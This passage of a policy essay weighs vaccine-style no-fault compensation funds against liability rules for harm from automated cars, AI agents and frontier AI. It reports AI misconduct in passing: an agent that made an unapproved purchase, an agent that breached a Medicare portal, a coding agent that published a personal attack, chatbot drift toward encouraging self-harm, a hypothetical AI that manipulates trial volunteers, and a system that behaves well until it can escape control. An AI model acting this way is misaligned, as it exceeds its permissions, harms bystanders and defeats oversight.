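Critics of strict manufacturer liability argue that it would raise prices and slow the spread of a technology that saves lives. Abraham and Rabin reply that the expected profits are large and that a steady levy is easier to plan for than lawsuits. Their reply is plausible for the total cost, but the levy would also cover unavoidable crashes, while in most states drivers of ordinary cars are liable only for negligence. The safer car could therefore look expensive by comparison. Abraham and Rabin suggest a temporary tax credit for part of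 this cost, which would help.

### What caused the injury?

Disputes over causation, which slowed the vaccine program, should be rarer after a crash. The impact happens at a known moment, injuries such as broken bones are immediate, and the car may have recorded the event. Under MER, nobody has to prove why the software failed, either. Abraham and Rabin therefore expect few difficult decisions about eligibility.

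Some disputes about causation would remain. Back pain that appears weeks after a minor collision raises the same problem as an off-Table vaccine claim, because many people have back pain without a crash. A pedestrian who steps directly in front of a car might get nothing, since the injury would not "arise out of" the car's operation.

Crashes between automated and ordinary cars are the largest difficulty. MER's threshold is 25% of vehicles being automated. If vehicles collided at random at that point, 37.5% of two-car crashes would be mixed and only about 6% would involve two automated cars. Abraham and Rabin consider letting people hurt in the ordinary car keep their tort claims, claim from MER, or buy their own no-fault insurance. Letting them claim from MER would push manufacturers to build cars that avoid bad drivers, but it could also make manufacturers pay a drunk driver who caused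 the crash. A possible compromise would exclude egregiously negligent drivers when the automated car played only a minimal part. Officials would then have to judge fault and causation after all, and mixed crashes would be most common in the system's early years.

### A vaccine-style fund for cars

*Compensation at the Crossroads* (Pearl, 2019) proposes a fund that follows the VICP more closely. It would also cover only injuries and deaths in Level 4 and 5 crashes, but it would begin before the technology became common, to give courts time to develop the law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), rather than a court, would run it. Victims would have to file with the fund before suing. They could accept its offer and waive their right to sue the manufacturer, designer or programmer, or reject it and go to court.

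Manufacturers could choose whether to take part. Those that did would have to share data with NHTSA and join a design improvement program. The agency could require them to disclose security weaknesses, install a software patch or fix a design problem by a deadline.

A sales tax, split between buyer and seller, would finance the fund. Pearl estimates that less than $1,000 per vehicle would be enough, but she counts only about half as many fatal crashes and injuries as her assumptions imply. She starts with 35,000 fatal crashes and 2.4 million injuries a year and assumes that automation prevents 94% of them, which would leave 2,100 fatal crashes and 144,000 injuries. At her average costs of $1.4 million per death and $7,000 per injury, the fund would owe about $3.9 billion a year, not $2 billion. That is about $530 per vehicle if manufacturers sell 7.4 million a year, or $1,580 if they sell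 2.5 million. The $7,000 average also leaves out the most serious 3% of injury crashes. But Pearl charges one year's buyers for the crashes of a fully automated national fleet, which greatly overstates the cost in the early years. The tax would probably still be a small part of a car's price.

Her reading of the VICP is too generous. She describes its process as non-adversarial and treats more than 12,000 filings as a sign that it has at least partly met its goals. But people with vaccine injuries have to file there before they can sue, so the number of filings doesn't show that the program handles their claims quickly or well. Her fund might still work better than the VICP, because the cause of a crash injury is usually easier to establish than that of a vaccine injury.

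A flat tax charges careful and careless manufacturers the same amount per car. Pearl acknowledges that compensation funds can weaken the incentive to improve safety, but argues that her design program would make up for it. That depends on NHTSA, whose record Abraham and Rabin criticize. They cite a 2015 federal audit, prompted by General Motors' recall of faulty ignition switches, which found that the agency's staff lacked training in statistics and did not follow up on the data they received. Mandatory data-sharing would give NHTSA more data without making its staff better at using it. A levy based on each company's injury record, as in MER, would be a more reliable incentive.

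Some victims also want a public explanation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, scores of families turned down a federal compensation fund and sued, hoping to expose failures in airline security. Nearly all of them settled, so lawsuits do not guarantee a public explanation either.

### Europe's preference for liability rules

In a non-binding resolution in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for certain categories of robots, similar to car insurance. Producers or owners would buy the insurance, and a fund would pay for damage that no policy covered. Companies and owners who contributed to the fund might receive limited liability in return. The resolution left open whether contributors would pay once or periodically. Insurers would have struggled to set premiums for new kinds of robots with no history of losses. The fund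 could have filled gaps in coverage, but someone would still have had to set the contributions.

The Commission chose to revise liability law instead. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), sees the withdrawal as a sign that traditional liability law is incompatible with modern AI. But the Commission said it did not foresee an agreement, which is weak support for such a broad conclusion.

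The revised Product Liability Directive did become law and is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and holds manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. Victims still have to bring a claim about a defective product. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who find nobody liable or whose defendant is insolvent.

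### Harm that nobody foresaw

Courts often limit liability to harm that a defendant could have foreseen. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) argue in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* that some AI systems fail in ways that nobody could have predicted, leaving victims without a claim. They propose guarantee schemes modeled on the funds that protect bank depositors and investors. AI companies in each sector would have to pay into a fund in advance, with riskier companies paying more. Victims who accepted an award would waive their right to sue. Erdélyi and Erdélyi take this rule from Pearl and adopt her favorable view of compensation funds without examining the VICP's record.

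Their examples do not show that unforeseeable harm is common. In one, researchers trained a program on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies in which only the wolves stood in snow, and it learned to recognize snow. The researchers had chosen the pictures to cause this mistake, so they foresaw it. The law may also require only that the general type of harm was foreseeable, as Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge.

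They would also pay claims that are too complex, costly or uncertain to litigate. Victims would then not have to prove that their injury was unforeseeable, but a fund meant as a narrow backstop could become a general alternative to suing AI companies and cost much more.

Setting the levy would be difficult in either case. It is easier for a deposit guarantee fund, because the amount of money insured is known and a bank failure is easy to recognize. Erdélyi and Erdélyi suggest basing the levy on the damages that victims might win in court and on methods that financial regulators use to measure risk. This could work for familiar accidents but would help little with the unforeseeable ones that are the main reason for the fund.

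### Harm from supervised experiments

Tran's own proposal concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which governments relax some rules so that companies can test new products under supervision. The companies usually remain liable for any harm. Tran argues that negligence will be hard to prove if a company followed the relaxed rules, and that a government that designs and promotes the experiment shares responsibility for the result. Tran therefore proposes a state-backed fund that would pay victims without proof of fault or a defect. *Who Foots the Bill?* presents the fund as a complement to strict liability, but *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) leaves open whether it should eventually replace lawsuits and how governments and companies should divide the cost. Neither paper sets a levy or adds safety duties beyond those of the sandbox.

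Tran models the fund on vaccine injury programs, describing them as a streamlined alternative to lawsuits. Tran cites their growth as evidence of increasing support: no-fault vaccine programs spread from 28 countries in 2019 to more than 130 within two years. But adoption by governments is poor evidence that the programs treat victims fairly, since very few CICP claims succeed. The VICP is also a weak precedent for public funding because it is funded by a tax on vaccines.

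A no-fault rule also does not remove the problem of proving causation. Someone refused a loan by an opaque AI system would still have to show that the refusal resulted from an error by the system and not from their finances.

Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for private companies' experiments. Tran replies that the public benefits from the tests, that small companies may be unable to pay, and that governments can deter carelessness in other ways. These are good reasons to guarantee that victims are compensated, but the government could pay them and then recover the money from any company able to afford it.

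### Small losses from AI agents

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund as one model for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The fund pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the cost. In the report's title, the "stick" is tort law, the "carrot" is immunity in exchange for safety measures such as outside audits, and the "net" is no-fault compensation. Haykel offers options for the net rather than a finished plan. Companies would finance a fund that pays for listed kinds of harm, and victims might keep the right to sue over severe injuries, as they do under no-fault car insurance.

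In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards against unapproved purchases. Haykel suggests a pilot fund to cover financial agents' unauthorized transactions above a minimum amount. Bank records and the user's instructions would settle many of these claims, although some users would disagree with the company about what they had authorized.

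Haykel cites the more than $4 billion the VICP has paid as a precedent, but that total does not show whether injured people received enough or waited too long. The program has spent decades disputing which injuries vaccines cause, although the report describes those injuries as relatively predictable compared with harm from AI agents. A list of covered harms would save time only if most claims clearly matched it.

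The most serious practical problem, which Haykel acknowledges, is that nobody has enough data to set the levy. Also, if joining is voluntary, the safest companies may stay out to avoid subsidizing the others. Haykel proposes a federal incident reporting system and narrow pilots. These would produce good data on frequent, modest losses but very little on rare, large ones, and the report deliberately excludes catastrophic harm.

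| Scheme and its model | What triggers payment | Who pays | Right to sue | Safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICP | Table injury, or proof that the vaccine caused the harm | Vaccine buyers, through a flat tax per disease | After the program's decision, on limited grounds | Injury reports and records; HHS must promote safer vaccines |
| Abraham and Rabin's MER (workers' compensation) | Injury from operating a Level 4 or 5 vehicle | Manufacturers, by market share and later by injury record | Mostly lost; punitive claims and suits against outsiders remain | None beyond the levy's incentive |
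| Pearl (VICP) | Injury in a Level 4 or 5 crash | Buyers and sellers, through a sales tax | Lost on accepting an award | Data-sharing and design fixes |
| European Parliament, 2017 (car insurance) | Robot damage that no insurance covers | Producers, owners or other contributors | Possibly limited | None tied to the fund |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi (financial guarantees, Pearl) | Unforeseeable harm, or a claim too hard to litigate | AI companies, by sector and risk | Lost on accepting an award | None beyond the levy's incentive |
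| Tran (vaccine programs) | Harm from a sandbox experiment | The state, perhaps with companies | Undecided | Sandbox supervision |
| Haykel (several, including the VICP) | Listed harm from an AI agent | AI companies; levy undecided | Options include suits over severe harm | Audits, if combined with immunity |

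## Does the vaccine bargain fit harm from frontier AI?

Most of the funds proposed for vehicles and AI agents would deal with frequent, modest accidents. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could also cause far greater harm, and its developers are in a very different position from the vaccine makers of 1986.

### Supply and insurance

Congress shielded vaccine makers because they were leaving the market and a shortage could have brought back preventable disease. AI companies are investing at record scale even though they have no such shield and injured people can already sue them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer that carelessly builds or releases a system may owe damages for resulting physical harm or property damage.

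Nuclear power offers a better argument for acting early. US companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because an accident could have cost more than they or their insurers could pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which shared out the cost of accidents. A liability shield can therefore help an industry start as well as survive, but frontier AI developers have not been reluctant to build.

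A loss of insurance would be a closer parallel. In 1976 insurers refused to cover the makers of swine flu vaccine, so Congress made the federal government the defendant instead. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies, but Tran reports that insurers at Lloyd's and elsewhere have begun to cover losses such as those from chatbot errors. Such exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and they have not stopped developers from releasing models. If cover did disappear, the direct remedy would be a public backstop for insurers, which Congress could provide without blocking any lawsuits.

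### Who owes the injured

A vaccinated child takes a small risk partly to protect other people, often because the law requires it. Tran doubts that the same argument for public compensation applies to AI, because private companies develop it for profit, its outputs are not clearly a public good, and a state-backed fund could leave the public with the losses while the companies keep the gains. Tran would accept public funding mainly where a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

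This is a good objection to using taxpayers' money, but a levy on AI companies would avoid it. The case for compensating bystanders also still holds. Someone whose medical records are exposed by an AI agent did not choose the risk and may gain nothing from the product. That person has as strong a claim to compensation as a child injured by a vaccine, but that is no reason to protect the company from a lawsuit.

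### Approval before release

A vaccine needs a license from the FDA before its maker can sell it. Federal review of frontier models began as a voluntary arrangement, under an executive order that President Trump signed in or shortly before June 2026 (Roll Call, 2026), but has since become more like a requirement. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

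The gap with vaccines is therefore narrower than it was a year ago, but it is harder to say what an approval would certify for AI than for a vaccine. A vaccine trial tests one product for one purpose against outcomes that doctors know how to measure, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses and can be connected to tools that the testers never saw. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that regulators cannot write rules that would make frontier AI safe, short of banning models above some level of capability. That may be too pessimistic about testing for particular dangers, such as the ability to break into a network. Still, a liability shield based on today's reviews would depend on a test for which Congress has set no standard.

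### Two cases and an imagined AI injury table

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in November that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. An AI injury table could plausibly list "unauthorized access to a computer system by an AI agent", with access logs as the required proof. The agency that runs the portal could then recover the cost of investigating and repairing the breach without having to explain why the agent did it. The filing deadline would have to run from the discovery of the harm, because a victim may not learn of it for months.

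Later losses would be harder to trace to the breach. If criminals opened a bank account in a patient's name a year afterward, they might have taken the details from some other breach, so the patient would have to prove causation, as in an off-Table claim. An American fund would also have to decide whether to pay Australians at all. Nuclear law had this problem for decades. Tran notes that until the late 1980s, an accident in a country that had joined one of the two main liability treaties did not automatically create liability for damage in a country that had joined the other.

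In the second case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, alleging that one of them contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide in 2024. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) draws on the case for a scenario in which a chatbot drifts toward encouraging self-harm over long conversations with a vulnerable user, although nobody told it to.

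A table could not sensibly list every suicide within, say, 30 days of chatbot use. Many people in distress talk to chatbots, and some would have died anyway, so the fund would pay for deaths the product did not cause. The old Table entry for seizures after the DTP vaccine probably had the same flaw. A narrower entry might cover only suicides that followed chatbot messages encouraging self-harm. Special masters would then have to judge the chatbot's messages and how it should have responded, which comes close to asking whether the product was defective.

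Garcia's claim would therefore probably go off-Table. Under the three-part *Althen* test, the theory would be that the messages deepened the boy's distress, and the interval between the messages and his death would be easy to establish. The dispute would be about whether the messages led to his death, since illness, family trouble and events at school can all contribute to a suicide. Claimants would have an advantage that vaccine families lacked if the company keeps the conversation and has to hand it over. Yao would make such logs the main evidence in lawsuits over AI agents.

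A no-fault fund would help most when someone has clearly been harmed but it is unclear who is responsible. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom and had not read the post. In court, the operator and the AI developer could each blame the other. A fund could pay the victim before that dispute was settled, although somebody would still have to decide whose levy to raise.

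### One very large loss

If a single AI failure caused a hypothetical $100 billion of damage, a fund holding $5.67 billion, as much as the VICP has paid since 1988, would run out after paying 5.7% of the losses. If the fund raised $131 million a year, as the vaccine tax did in fiscal 2025, collecting $100 billion would take more than 760 years.

The VICP works financially because vaccine injury claims are numerous, mostly unconnected and small compared with the fund, so last year's claims predict next year's fairly well. But a flaw in a widely used AI model could injure many people at once, since companies build many products on the same model.

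Past claims are also a poor guide to the risk of rare events. If a $100 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the correct levy is $1 billion a year. But there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, and a levy based on past claims would then be zero. If the annual chance were 0.1%, the correct levy would be $100 million a year, and the chance of ten years without a disaster would be 99%. Ten such years would therefore hardly help an official tell the two risks apart, although one requires ten times the levy of the other. Even a correct levy could fail, because the fund would hold only $5 billion if the disaster came in the fifth year.

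Nuclear law deals with this by deciding in advance who will pay after an accident. The Price-Anderson Act originally required reactor operators to carry about $60 million of private insurance and put a federal guarantee above it. Congress later replaced most of the guarantee with a charge that every operator in the country must pay if any of them has a serious accident. The insurance and the charge together now provide roughly $16 billion. The Paris Convention of 1960 and its supplement, which cover much of western Europe, require at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member countries together. Victims claim from the operator alone and don't have to prove fault.

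Such a system would suit AI better than a vaccine-style fund. If five frontier developers shared the hypothetical $100 billion equally, each would owe $20 billion. The largest technology companies could probably pay that, but a younger one might not be able to. Tran thinks choosing one party to bear the liability may be close to infeasible, because developers, businesses that adapt models and users all contribute to the harm. The choice looks easier for frontier models, since only a handful of companies build them, and is hardest for models that anyone can download and modify.

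Even the nuclear layers would cover only about 16% of a $100 billion loss, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the American cap limits what operators pay but not the harm.

### The incentive to take care

A flat levy weakens the incentive to take care because a company bears the full cost of a precaution but shares the benefit with its competitors. Suppose ten AI companies contribute equally to a fund, and one of them could spend $10 million on a safeguard that would prevent $30 million of expected harm. If the company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would buy the safeguard and come out $20 million ahead. Under the flat levy, the safeguard saves the fund $30 million, but each company's contribution falls by only $3 million, so the company that bought it is $7 million worse off. If the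 law also bars victims from suing, only regulation and the company's reputation give it a reason to buy the safeguard.

Vaccine makers pay the same flat levy, but the FDA also regulates them. No regulator has comparable statutory powers over AI developers, so the design of the fund matters more for AI.

Charging each company for the harm its own products cause, as MER would, solves the problem in this example. But it works only when losses are frequent, because when they are rare, a reckless company can have as clean a record as a careful one. Officials could instead base the levy on tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards, but the levy would then match the risk only as well as the tests measure it.

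Safety conditions avoid the need to price the risk, provided somebody enforces them. The Vaccine Act is a discouraging precedent, since HHS could not find the safety reports the Act required it to send Congress. Preserving the right to sue would do more, because it gives people outside government a reason to look for carelessness, but only if people can use that right in practice. The VICP formally preserves it, yet hardly anybody exercises it. An AI fund could instead recover its payments from the company responsible, as the US oil spill fund does. This would largely preserve the company's incentive to prevent any loss it could afford to cover.

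### Weil's alternative

Weil would make frontier developers strictly liable. American law already applies that rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil argues that courts ask too narrow a question under negligence law. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk of driving such a large vehicle. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would not hold. Strict liability would make the company consider whether to release the model at all.

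Some disasters would still be too large for any company to pay for. Once a loss is large enough to bankrupt the developer, any further loss costs the developer nothing. Weil proposes adding punitive damages for near misses. For example, an AI system running a clinical trial might fail to find volunteers honestly and manipulate people into joining. If some of them suffered severe side effects and sued, the company would pay for their injuries and also for the risk it had taken that a similar system would do something far worse.

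The direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor, so a no-fault fund would pay out little and charge OpenAI little. But if the breach revealed a danger of much worse intrusions, OpenAI would have to pay for that danger under Weil's rule.

The proposal depends on how often near misses occur. Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion and its systems carry some risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. By Weil's reasoning, punitive damages could reflect the whole risk only if at least 100 near misses occurred for each catastrophe. With ten, the damages would reflect a tenth of the risk. Weil accepts this limit and would consider licensing if near misses proved rare. They might well be rare in the worst cases because, as Weil also notes, a system that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape control.

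The plan also faces legal obstacles. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts seldom add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and typically do not apply strict liability to a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional, and Weil's rule might call for a multiple in the hundreds. Legislation could settle whether strict liability applies, but it could not remove a constitutional limit on punitive damages. Strict liability for harm that developers can afford to pay for is therefore the more practical half of the plan.

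### A shield that companies have to earn

Others would limit liability only for developers that meet safety conditions. Kierans and colleagues note that courts in negligence cases may already treat failure to follow voluntary standards as evidence of carelessness, though following common practice does not always protect a defendant. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat's owner liable for lacking a working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body certify developers' safety practices and documentation, and that liability caps be used to encourage developers to join. They cite Price-Anderson as a model, but reactor operators needed a federal license in any case, so the Act is not evidence that a cap would attract companies to a voluntary scheme.

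An earned shield is attractive because it would give companies predictable costs and regulators more information. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI systems safe, so a company could follow every best practice and still release something dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may protect developers that comply with regulations, but they urge caution, partly because rules can fall behind the technology and companies can influence the regulator.

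A rebuttable presumption would be a more cautious reward than immunity. Courts could presume that an AI developer took due care if it passed an independent audit, much as they presume under the Vaccine Act that a compliant manufacturer's warnings were adequate. Victims could still win by showing that the developer had hidden a known danger from the auditor.

### US law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on liability for harm from frontier AI, so state tort law still governs most claims. Yao explains that under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

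Most of the federal proposals would make developers easier to sue. The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Medicare breach would fit that description. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), emphasizes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and does not mention liability to victims. It describes the bill as a minimum that states could add to. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

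Other bills focus on lawsuits. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). The bill's supporters argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

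The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on the liability of developers and of deployers, the businesses that put AI systems to use. According to a committee summary, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law. This would settle whether AI systems count as products, which is in doubt because courts have often declined to treat software as one. A broader March 2026 draft from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office has developer and deployer liability sections with the same titles.

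The clearest proposal in the other direction is Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) gives the bill's official purpose as establishing "immunity from civil liability for certain artificial intelligence developers" and lists no action after its introduction in June 2025. The Independent reported that developers would have to disclose how their systems work, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use them would remain liable for errors in their work. The bill would give developers immunity in return for disclosure, but without a compensation fund like the one Congress created for vaccine injuries.

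Several drafts would also preempt state AI laws, but that would not necessarily block victims' lawsuits. According to the American Action Forum, a House draft from June 2026 would block state rules on developing frontier models for three years but leave product liability to the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. How much such a law protected developers would depend on whether its preemption clause covered ordinary tort claims. Courts did not settle a similar question about the Vaccine Act until 2011.
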